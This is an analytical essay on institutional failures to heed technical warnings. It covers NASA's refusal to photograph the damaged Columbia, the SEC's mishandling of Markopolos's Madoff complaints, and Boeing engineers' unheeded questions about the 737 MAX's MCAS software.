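- January 21: A United Space Alliance manager, whose employees are on the debris team, asks Lambert Austin, a senior manager in Houston, what it would take to get pictures.
- January 21: The whole debris team agrees to ask for pictures. Its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emails his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

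Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, and by the morning of January 22 military staff were identifying equipment that could take the pictures. Austin then told Ham about the request, and she asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them did, and NASA canceled the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency had made and withdrawn it within 90 minutes.

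Ham later said she had not known the debris team wanted pictures. She had never asked its members, although they were analyzing the strike. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the flight's chain of command, so managers who heard of it took it for an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

The team understood the cancellation as a refusal. A contractor manager told one of its leaders that NASA would seek pictures only if they were a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what that phrase meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show that it was bad before they could get any. As with the O-rings, managers had put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", printed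 it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day an official from Mission Control offered to pursue the request through her own department, but he declined because he thought the managers had already decided.

### The right question and the refused check

Later on the morning of the cancellation, Ham emailed Austin and another manager to ask whether they could say that lost foam would never cause dangerous damage, because it was so light. Austin answered "NO" and listed the places where a strike could be most serious, including the RCC panels. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile specialist, also replied that a large enough piece could lead to a burn-through and the loss of the crew, though he expected only a shallow gouge this time. The Board concluded that the key managers "were asking the right question and admitting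 the danger". They knew that foam could destroy a shuttle and that the danger this time depended on how hard and where the piece had hit.

A picture was the obvious way to find out whether the foam had damaged Columbia, and Ham could order one without understanding Crater. It would have required only some maneuvering and a pause in the science experiments. According to notes of a conversation that day, Ham said the program was no longer pursuing pictures because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

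That would have been a good reason if it had been true. Let q be the chance that the foam had made a dangerous hole, r the chance of saving the crew if NASA found it in time, L the value of the shuttle and the lives aboard, and C the cost of the pictures. Taking the pictures was worthwhile if q × r × L was greater than C. If q was only 1% and r only 10%, NASA should have been willing to pay up to a thousandth of L. Ham's remark implied that r was zero, but nobody had studied whether it was.

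Managers also said that earlier military pictures had been poor. But no one in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the equipment could do, and the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had asked about the likely quality or cost. Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request military pictures, but the managers who canceled the request did not use his knowledge.

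Two other checks would have been even simpler. An astronaut had filmed the tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of the video, and the Board believed he had more. The rest might have shown how much foam was missing, but nobody asked him for it. On January 29 a NASA safety official passed on a new offer from the military to photograph Columbia. The head of space flight accepted only on condition that it did not interfere with anything else, and the military took no pictures.

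### Relying on a tile specialist

Ham and her colleagues consulted Schomburg, whom they regarded as an authority on the shuttle's heat protection. He told them repeatedly that any damage would only need repair after landing and that pictures were unnecessary. Schomburg knew tiles but was not an expert on RCC, and the first reports had placed the strike at or near the front edge of the wing, where the RCC panels were.

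The managers assumed Schomburg's expertise was broader than it was. They could have found its limits without any engineering knowledge by asking whether he also knew the carbon panels. He was also only one expert, and the managers did not seek the opinions of the debris team's members, the obvious people to check his view.

But asking the right specialist might not have been enough. On January 17, before any analysis of the strike, a United Space Alliance manager emailed colleagues that RCC was "extremely resilient" and that the engineer responsible for it agreed the strike posed no serious threat. The manager added that, according to an existing analysis, a shuttle could survive one re-entry even with a penetrated panel, but did not give the size of the hole. The Board cites an analysis that put the limit at a quarter of an inch in the lower surfaces of panels 8 to 10 and one inch elsewhere.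 A manager who asked how big a hole the shuttle could survive would have learned that the reassurance applied only to very small holes.

### The January 24 briefing

On the night of January 23, before the debris team had presented its results, a flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike in case a reporter asked about it. He wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

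The team did so at seven the next morning. So many engineers came that they lined the hallway outside. For 40 minutes the presenters went through five possible strikes, nearly all of them on tile. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater on foam hundreds of times larger than any test piece. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

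An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized this for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where and at what angle it hit, but he did not say that the foam was far outside Crater's range or that the RCC conclusion rested on a judgment that overrode the formula. Ham asked whether "no burn through" meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. Schomburg repeated his opinion, which some people on the phone could not hear. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

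In fairness to Ham, the experts had told her that the shuttle was safe to land. Rocha himself became more comfortable after talking to Boeing's analysts on January 26, and the next day he and several other engineers told a manager that they agreed with the conclusion. But most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures. They had reported finding no proof of danger, though they lacked the means to find it, and by the time this reached Ham it had become a statement that there was no danger.

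### The slide

Edward Tufte, who had blamed the Challenger engineers' charts, also criticized a slide from this briefing, and the Board printed his analysis. According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism" in predicting tile penetration. The body had 11 short sentences at six levels of importance. The most important fact, that the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches against 3 in the tests, was at the bottom in small type. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from an effect barely worth noticing to damage that would kill the crew. Tufte suggested that an accurate title would have called the models irrelevant.

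He was right about the slide, since a reader who stopped at the title would have taken away nearly the opposite of what the data supported. It is less clear that the slide affected the decision. Ham had canceled the pictures two days earlier, McCormack did not show the charts at her meeting, and the presenters had explained the size problem aloud to the people who did see them. The slide was also about tile, so redesigning it would not have shown what foam could do to RCC. The Board made a stronger complaint, that NASA officials routinely used slides in place of technical reports. Nobody on the Mission Management Team asked for a written account of the analysis, which would at least have had room for its assumptions.

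### Firing foam at a wing

Even after the accident, many people at NASA did not believe that foam could break an RCC panel. Staff at the Marshall center insisted, despite the other evidence, that the piece could not have been larger than 855 cubic inches. A NASA working group wanted to use the impact tests to validate Crater. The Board decided to take an active part in planning the tests.

Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute used a gas gun built to study bird strikes on aircraft. They first fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door and found insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. The debris team was therefore probably right about the tiles, though its reasoning was partly flawed.

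In tests on RCC panels, a block of foam fired at panel 6, taken from the shuttle Discovery, left a 5.5-inch crack. Unless it grew, the crack would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious damage. A 1.67-pound block fired at 777 feet per second at panel 8, taken from Atlantis, knocked out a hole about 16 inches by 17. Columbia's recovered debris and onboard sensor data had already indicated that the heat got in at panel 8. The foam hit the test panel at 25 degrees, a little steeper than the 10 to 20 degrees investigators had estimated for Columbia, even after adding three degrees to that estimate for the foam's spin. The test may therefore have exaggerated the damage somewhat, but together with the debris it leaves little doubt about the cause.

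Air Force radar had also recorded a small object drifting away from Columbia on January 17, but analysts noticed it only when they reviewed the data after the accident. A fragment of RCC panel was the only item they tested that matched the object.

The Board found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both materials. The measurements were good. The team's best estimates of the foam's volume and speed, 1,200 cubic inches and 477 miles per hour, were close to the later ones of 1,200 and 528. But they seem not to have been enough to determine the damage. In tests first done in 2003, similar blocks of foam cracked one panel and made a huge hole in another, though the setups differed. Without those tests, engineers working from the measurements could reasonably have said only that a hole was possible, so they needed to look for one.

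### Could NASA have saved the crew?

At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the hole early. The study assumed that managers asked for pictures on the third day of the flight, that the pictures were inconclusive, and that two days later astronauts went outside and found the damage. NASA considered this inspection easy. The crew would then have rested to save air. They could have stayed in orbit until February 15, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide would have run out.

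The better option was a rescue by Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for a March 1 launch. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. That would have left five days to reach Columbia and transfer the astronauts by spacewalk. The other option, which NASA rated "high risk", was for Columbia's crew to stuff the hole with metal and a bag of water that would freeze, then bail out before landing.

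The Board called the rescue "challenging but feasible". Preparations would have had to go without a problem, and NASA would have had to launch Atlantis with the same foam problem that had damaged Columbia. The Board thought a rescue conceivable if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight, January 22, which was the day Ham canceled the request. The two requests of January 21 may therefore have come too late, or at least would have used up much of the plan's five-day margin. The request of January 17 came early enough, but Hale did not call the military about it until January 22.

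The people who did the study also knew that the hole was there. Still, the study refutes the claim that nothing could have been done. The chance of a successful rescue was well above zero, and by the earlier arithmetic even a small chance justified taking the pictures.

### Where the warning failed

The failure was partly one of transmission, because the debris team's reasons for wanting pictures never reached Ham and its doubts about Crater were lost in a three-minute summary. There was also a failure to understand the difference between tile and RCC. But the managers knew enough by January 22 to see that they were uncertain about something that could kill the crew, so turning down a way to reduce that uncertainty was mainly a failure of judgment.

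The schedule probably also influenced that judgment. NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a major part of the space station, and a serious foam problem would have delayed the next shuttle. At the January 21 meeting, Ham said that the foam was "not really a factor during the flight" and that she was more interested in whether the case for flying after earlier foam losses had been sound. The Board concluded that the managers' concern was mostly about the schedule. No document shows anyone accepting a risk to the crew to save time, and Ham seems to have believed that there was no problem to find.

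The Board suggested that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." For every dent, this demand would be as impossible to meet as the demand for proof of danger, since shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles. It works for a strike this large because someone could inspect the shuttle for damage. Most such requests for pictures would have been false alarms, but each would have taken only a few hours away from experiments.

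### Independent technical authority

The commission that investigated Challenger had recommended an independent safety office. NASA set one up at headquarters in 1986, but without direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at the field centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors objected to this in 1990, and a NASA review team again found too little independence in 1999. By 2003 one safety official in Houston held four roles and was in effect reviewing his own work. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the debris team's meetings without challenging anything, and NASA's top safety official let the shuttle managers decide whether to get pictures of Columbia.

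The Board's main organizational recommendation was an independent technical authority, made up of engineers who would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle program's managers had held all of these powers while also being responsible for the budget and launch dates.

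Such an authority would probably have made the most difference in October 2002, when managers chose not to classify the lost foam as an anomaly. Whether it would have saved Columbia after the foam struck is less certain. A separate budget protects engineers from pressure, but they might still have shared the belief, common among engineers as well as managers, that foam could not hurt RCC. A safety contractor who took part in the debris analysis agreed with its conclusion. An independent reviewer would have had to test a panel or insist on a picture to catch the error.

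Two other recommendations dealt with that. The Board told NASA to require military pictures of every shuttle in orbit, and to develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in space. With routine pictures, engineers would not have to prove a "mandatory need", and managers would not have to judge whether the engineers' worry was sound before anyone looked. NASA did develop repair methods. Air & Space Magazine's *Shuttle Tiles* describes a coating that helps damaged tiles shed heat, which astronauts tested on the later flight STS-114, but this coating would not have closed a hole like Columbia's.

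The shuttle's later record is weak evidence about whether the reforms worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle. But it had lost two in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely even without the reforms.

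## 2000 to 2008: the SEC and the warnings about Madoff

In 2000, 2001 and 2005, Harry Markopolos, a Boston specialist in options and similar contracts, warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, about Bernard Madoff. He said that Madoff, a celebrated Wall Street broker, was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. The SEC's inspector general later found that many of the agency's staff could not follow the warning. NASA's managers, by contrast, could follow most of what their engineers told them. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when clients were asking for more cash than he had. Senators put the amount stolen at $50 billion or more.

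The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, which led to three examinations and two investigations, according to its inspector general's *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). None of the examinations or investigations seriously tested whether Madoff was trading at all. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people, and found no evidence that bribery, friendship or pressure from senior officials explained the failure.

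### What Markopolos noticed

In late 1999 Markopolos's employer asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could compete for the same clients. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page description. Madoff called the strategy a "split-strike conversion", and it had three parts:

- He bought shares in 30 to 35 of the large companies in the S&P 100, a stock market index.
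- He sold call options on the index. The buyers paid him a fee, and in return he owed them any rise above a set level.
- He bought put options on the index, which worked like insurance and paid him if it fell below a lower level.

Suppose the shares cost $100 and move with the index, and the two levels correspond to $102 and $98. If we ignore the price of the options, Madoff ends up with $102 when the shares rise to $110 and $98 when they fall to $90. Between those levels he gains and loses with the market. The options limit his losses, but he should still lose a little in most months when the market falls.

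Madoff's reported returns did not behave this way. In the 87 months to March 2000, the broader S&P 500 index fell in 28 months, but Madoff reported a loss in only three. Markopolos also calculated the correlation between the two sets of returns, a measure of how closely they moved together. He expected between 30% and 60% for this strategy and got 6%.

Madoff's largest reported monthly loss was 0.55%. If he held 33 stocks in equal amounts, each made up about 3% of the portfolio, so an 18% fall in one of them would have caused a loss that large with the others flat. Put options on the whole index would have given little protection against a fall in a single stock.

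Madoff's answer to all of this was that he sold his shares before the market fell. He told investigators that he had a gut feel for the market. Someone who believed he had such a talent could accept the smooth returns, and it took some experience of investing to judge how implausible that talent was.

Markopolos argued that there were too few S&P 100 options for Madoff's claimed strategy, however talented Madoff was. One option contract covers 100 times the index, so with the index at 600 it protects $60,000 of shares. In 2005 Markopolos told the SEC that a single client fund had more than $5 billion with Madoff. Protecting $5 billion would take about 83,000 put contracts, and the strategy also required selling calls. In 2000 Markopolos had checked the number of contracts outstanding, which the *Wall Street Journal* printed, and found in less than half an hour that there were not enough for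 the strategy.

Madoff could in theory have bought options privately from banks. Employees of another investment firm, in internal emails that SEC examiners found in 2004, thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of such large trades. When examiners asked Madoff about options in 2005, he said he had stopped using them in January 2004, which contradicted how the emails and the press described his strategy. The examiners did not ask the funds that invested with him which version was true.

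At first Markopolos was less certain what kind of fraud it was. In 2000 and 2001 he thought Madoff might be earning real profits by front-running, or illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. He dropped this theory as he learned how much money Madoff managed and how eagerly Madoff sought more. His 2005 report, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

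### How the staff judged him

According to Markopolos, the head of enforcement in the SEC's Boston office understood nothing he presented in 2000. In 2005 Markopolos spent several hours with another Boston official, Mike Garrity. When Garrity found some of the mathematics difficult, Markopolos explained it again at the whiteboard until Garrity understood. Someone without Markopolos's training could therefore learn enough to evaluate the warning, given time and a willingness to ask questions.

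Madoff's firm was in New York, so the SEC's Boston office passed the case to the New York office. Kotz described the transfer at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure ...* (2010). The head of the Boston office personally emailed the head of the New York office to stress that the complaint was important, and the Boston office later checked that someone was working on it.

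The SEC's New York staff doubted Markopolos's revised report almost at once. He sent it on November 7, 2005, and three days later the examiner Peter Lamore wrote in an email that Markopolos wanted to make money and was "on a fishing expedition" (*RE: Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*, Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005). Lamore thought that he and his colleagues understood Madoff's operations better than Markopolos did. Earlier messages about a collapsing Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him, but after reading the analysis he felt "much better that he [Markopolos] is incorrect".

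Lamore also noted that these were basically the same allegations the office had heard before, and he seems to have counted this against them. But a hedge fund manager had complained in 2003, and the investment firm's employees had reached similar conclusions while checking their own investments. If they had done their own analysis, their agreement with Markopolos was evidence that he was right. Kotz found that nobody at the SEC had considered the complaints together.

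The suspicion about money was understandable but mistaken. Markopolos's cover note did discuss a bounty, and he had first studied Madoff as a competitor. However, the SEC could then pay bounties only for insider-trading cases, which might have included front-running but not a Ponzi scheme. Kotz pointed out that a bounty hunter would have argued for front-running, which Markopolos called unlikely. In a passage of the report quoted by Skinner (2008), Markopolos wrote that no reward was due. He also wrote there that "very few people in the world" had the mathematical background to manage such products and that he was one of them, which may have been true but could also have made him sound like a crank.

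Madoff made a much better impression. He had served on SEC advisory committees, and he told junior examiners that he was on the short list to be the agency's next chairman. Many staff members did not believe that such a man could be running a Ponzi scheme. Goldman would have a novice use indirect evidence, including reputation and motive, but the staff's reading of both wrongly favored Madoff.

Madoff then told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, which improved his reputation further. One sophisticated hedge fund investor told Kotz he had been sure Madoff was honest because he had seen Markopolos's complaint and assumed the SEC would have caught any Ponzi scheme.

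### What the staff did not understand

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that the teams examining Madoff in 2004 and 2005 lacked the expertise to recognize signs of fraud. They did not understand how he carried out and settled his trades. Both teams concentrated on front-running, which one supervisor said "was the area of expertise for my crew", according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*.

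The enforcement lawyers who took up Markopolos's report in 2005 and 2006 had similar gaps, and none had ever investigated a Ponzi scheme. They did ask for some help with the options. One of them sent colleagues descriptions of the strategy and explained that she had no option contracts to show them because Madoff claimed not to have any (Suh, 2006, *Madoff (Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices, NY-7563-A)*).

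Two weeks later, the lawyers phoned an official at the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body. The lawyers were due to question Madoff under oath in two days, and they kept to that schedule. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints the inspector general's account of the call. The official answered "extremely basic questions" about options and told the lawyers they needed to do more homework. He and a colleague hung up thinking that some of the strategies were "over their heads".

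### The call nobody made

On May 19, 2006, Madoff testified that the trades for all his investment clients went through his account at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps electronic records of who holds which American shares. He gave the lawyers the account number. He later told Kotz's office that he had expected the lawyers to call DTC on Monday morning and "thought it was the end game, over." They never called, and Madoff was "astonished".

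This check was easy to make. DTC is independent of the brokers whose holdings it records, and the SEC could get its records without a subpoena. New York's examiners had already collected statements and trade confirmations that Madoff had sent to client funds in early 2005. After Madoff confessed, the inspector general's consultants compared these documents with independent records.

| | Madoff's documents for one client | Independent records for his whole firm |
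|---|---|---|
| Shares held in 14 large companies, January 26, 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 |
| Oracle shares traded, March 14, 2005 | 1,643,600 | About 136,850 |

Madoff claimed to hold almost 400 times as many of these shares for one client as DTC recorded for his entire firm. He claimed 12 times as much trading in Oracle, a software company, as the firm reported to the market. He had about 15 such clients, and much of the real trading probably belonged to his separate brokerage business, so the true gaps were larger.

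Kotz agreed with a senator that a single phone call would have exposed the fraud. In 2005 one call might not have been enough, because Madoff was telling examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and American records would not have included those trades. The consultants thought investigators would probably have needed to follow up with European institutions, though they noted that few American shares were traded there at that hour. After Madoff testified that everything went through DTC, he would have had more trouble explaining missing shares.

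SEC staff thought of asking outsiders several times without following through:

- 1992: Examiners want DTC's records but get them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- 2004: Examiners in Washington draft a letter asking NASD for trading data. They never send it, because they think the data would take too long to review.
- 2005: Barclays, a bank that Madoff said handled his trades, reports no recent activity in his account. An SEC assistant director assumes that he used a foreign broker, and the examiners do not recall seeing the reply.
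- 2006: NASD tells the enforcement lawyers that Madoff had no option positions on a particular date, and they take no further steps. They also draft a letter requesting documents about the European trades but decide not to send it.

At least one investor reportedly did better than the SEC without any legal powers. In an April 2008 email to the SEC, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos passed on a third-hand story about a fund manager who had asked Madoff for records of his option trades. The manager compared them with public price records, found that none matched, and withdrew the money.

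### Following an argument and testing its consequence

To follow Markopolos's argument, a lawyer had to understand what options do to a portfolio, what correlation to expect and how large the options market was. But the argument had a consequence that was easier to check. If Madoff was not trading, the shares on his clients' statements would be missing from DTC's records. The lawyer could test this by comparing two numbers, 90,200 and 35,682,300, without knowing anything about options.

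Skepticism about Markopolos was therefore a poor reason not to call. Suppose a lawyer thought he had only a 1% chance of being right, and an honest broker's records would fail to match one time in 100. If Madoff's records did not match, the chance of fraud would rise to about 50%, enough to justify a serious investigation. If they matched, the lawyer could dismiss the main accusation with far more confidence than Lamore got from reading the report.

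The right decision was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the SEC received more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year and could not pursue them all. But people who handled complaints told Kotz that they had rarely or never seen one so detailed, and the agency had already decided to investigate. According to Kotz, its lawyers worked hard but on the wrong questions. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his client funds had told their investors enough.

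The SEC's lawyers could not follow Markopolos's argument, which was a failure of understanding, and they chose not to test it, which was a failure of judgment much like NASA's refusal to obtain pictures of Columbia. Inexperience contributed to both failures, since an investigator who had handled a Ponzi scheme would have known to ask outsiders first. Transmission also failed to some extent, because junior and mid-level staff handled his complaint and the commissioners never heard of it.

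The check worked because the fraud was already under way and had left evidence that anyone could count. When a warning is about a future disaster, there may be no such evidence to check until the disaster happens.

### What the SEC changed

The inspector general's office made 37 recommendations to the examinations division, which accepted all of them. Examiners would have to confirm a sample of trades or balances with an independent party whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud. They would assess tips within 30 days and begin any resulting examination within 60. The office also wanted half the examination staff to earn a relevant professional qualification within three years.

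In September 2009 the SEC's acting head of examinations told senators that independent verification had become routine. The new head of enforcement was setting up five specialized units and a central office to sort tips. Specialists should be better at understanding a complaint like Markopolos's, but routine verification offers more protection against this failure because it does not depend on anyone understanding the complaint or believing the person who sent it.

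The early results are hard to interpret. The SEC brought 45 enforcement actions over Ponzi schemes in roughly the first eight months of 2009, substantially more than in the same period of 2008. But as Markopolos told the senators, the financial crisis had made investors wary, and many schemes were collapsing because they had run out of new money.

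## 2011 to 2020: engineers' concerns about the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

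Boeing engineers had asked about almost exactly this failure before the aircraft entered service. One of them was authorized to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The FAA apparently never received the engineers' questions before the first crash, whereas the SEC had Markopolos's reports on file and did not test them.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what happened inside Boeing. The committee's investigators collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, called the report the most scathing account so far. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and a House bill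 to reform aircraft certification appeared the same month, so the emails it quotes are better evidence than its own characterizations.

### How MCAS overcame the crews

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new airplane, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and farther forward. This changed how the plane handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls.

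The FAA requires a test in which pilots fly a steep, fast turn at a high angle of attack. The control column should resist smoothly as they pull it back, but on the MAX the resistance weakened. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not fix the problem well enough, so it added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

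At first MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed maneuvers that almost never occur on airline flights. In early 2016 test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees.

If the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the column was not enough, because the column moves the elevator, and MCAS moves the stabilizer, which can overpower the elevator. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian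 one.

Crews could break the cycle by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The day before the Lion Air plane crashed, it had the same fault but landed safely because a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew what to do. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know. They also had no way of knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

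### Why Boeing used one sensor

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing had built an earlier version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker, with three protections that the MAX version lacked. The tanker version used at least two sensors, it could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

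Sensors of this kind fail fairly often. They stick out from the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them, and CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as too mild to require a backup for the sensor, because it relied on the crew to respond. It expected pilots to treat the activation as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency they already trained for, and to react within about four seconds. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the MCAS "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

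A House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) fact sheet on the reform bill argues that MCAS's reliance on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Boeing and the FAA concluded that MCAS complied with the rules. The disagreement depends largely on how fast pilots react, because using a single sensor was defensible only if the crew could be relied on to respond in time to save the plane.

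### Ten seconds in a simulator

Boeing had evidence from the start that pilots might react too slowly to an unwanted MCAS activation. In late 2012, two of its test pilots faced one in a flight simulator during a steep turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with good teamwork. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutoff switches, which was too late to stop the plane from going too fast, and found the result "catastrophic".

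On November 1 a Boeing engineer emailed the pilots to ask whether Boeing should classify the failure as "hazardous" or "step up to catastrophic". Boeing could use the "hazardous" rating, and design MCAS accordingly, if pilots trained on the system would respond quickly enough. The "catastrophic" rating assumed that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time. The engineer had asked the right question and made clear that the milder rating depended on what pilots knew.

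Boeing kept the milder rating and then removed part of the basis for it. On March 30, 2016, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight manual, writing that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". A few hours earlier, Boeing's program leaders had approved the stronger version that also worked at low speeds. The FAA official who granted the request did not know about that approval, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew.

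Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the slow reaction and its catastrophic result. The wording hardly changed, even after Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents, but Boeing could find no record that anyone shared them with the agency.

Boeing told the committee that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which turned out to be wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries that reported in October 2019, partly supports this defense. It found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents often took much longer to react. The committee answers that Boeing, unlike the rest of the industry, had a result from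 its own simulator that contradicted the assumptions.

Boeing's rating required slow reactions to be very rare, but one of the two pilots in the simulator reacted slowly. Two pilots are a tiny sample, and recovering in a steep, fast turn is harder than in an ordinary climb. In one important respect, though, the simulator was easier than a real failure, because it left out the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. These include false airspeed and altitude warnings and a device that noisily shakes the control column. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS with all of these alarms going off at once.

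### The questions of 2015 and 2016

On December 17, 2015, fifteen months before the FAA certified the MAX, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the software did some checking. MCAS was vulnerable to such failures. The engineer was also an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf and is supposed to put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

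The same engineer raised a second concern in June 2016, after a test pilot found that the strengthened MCAS kept countering his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. At the engineer's suggestion, Boeing entered the problem in its tracking system, and specialists discussed it for about a week:

- June 15: An engineer asks what happens if the sensor is faulty. A colleague replies that then "MCAS shuts down immediately".
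- June 16 to 20: Another engineer asks whether the repeated activation is a safety issue. A colleague thinks not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and eventually end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position.
- June 22: Participants in a review meeting agree that a false reading would trigger other systems too and that the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. They see no need for a redesign or more flight tests.

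The first reply was wrong about the failure that mattered. Software can detect a sensor that sends no signal or an impossible one, but it can't recognize a false angle that is plausible without a second sensor for comparison. The second reply comes close to describing the Lion Air crash. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation "no worse than" a single one. This is true only if the pilot fully undoes each movement before the next begins. Otherwise the movements add up, and two of 2.5 degrees can leave the stabilizer 5 degrees out of position.

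The committee calls the engineers' concerns "remarkably prophetic", but that judgment partly reflects hindsight. Its staff already knew what had caused the crashes when they found these few emails among hundreds of thousands of pages. Engineers on any new airliner must constantly ask what happens when a part fails. Most of these questions probably have good answers, and a manager who halted the program for each one could not finish an airplane. Nobody in these exchanges recommended stopping anything, whereas Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching Challenger.

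But these questions were easy to test. An afternoon in a simulator could probably have shown whether MCAS shut down when fed a false angle. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing conceded that it had "identified and not analyzed" the effect of false sensor data, relying on engineering judgment. It also had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after strengthening MCAS. The specialists understood what their colleagues were asking, so this was a failure of judgment, and the worst part was that they answered from memory instead of running the test.

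### An approval without the details

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved both MCAS and its redesign. He told the committee's staff in May 2020 that at the time he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, had not known about the test pilot's slow response either.

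Warnings had also stopped at middle levels before the Challenger accident in 1986, but Boeing's structure made this especially likely. Teal was responsible for the airplane's design, testing and certification, but engineers reported to the heads of their specialties rather than directly to him. He said "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." An engineer with a doubt about MCAS could get an answer from colleagues in the same specialty and never have a reason to tell Teal.

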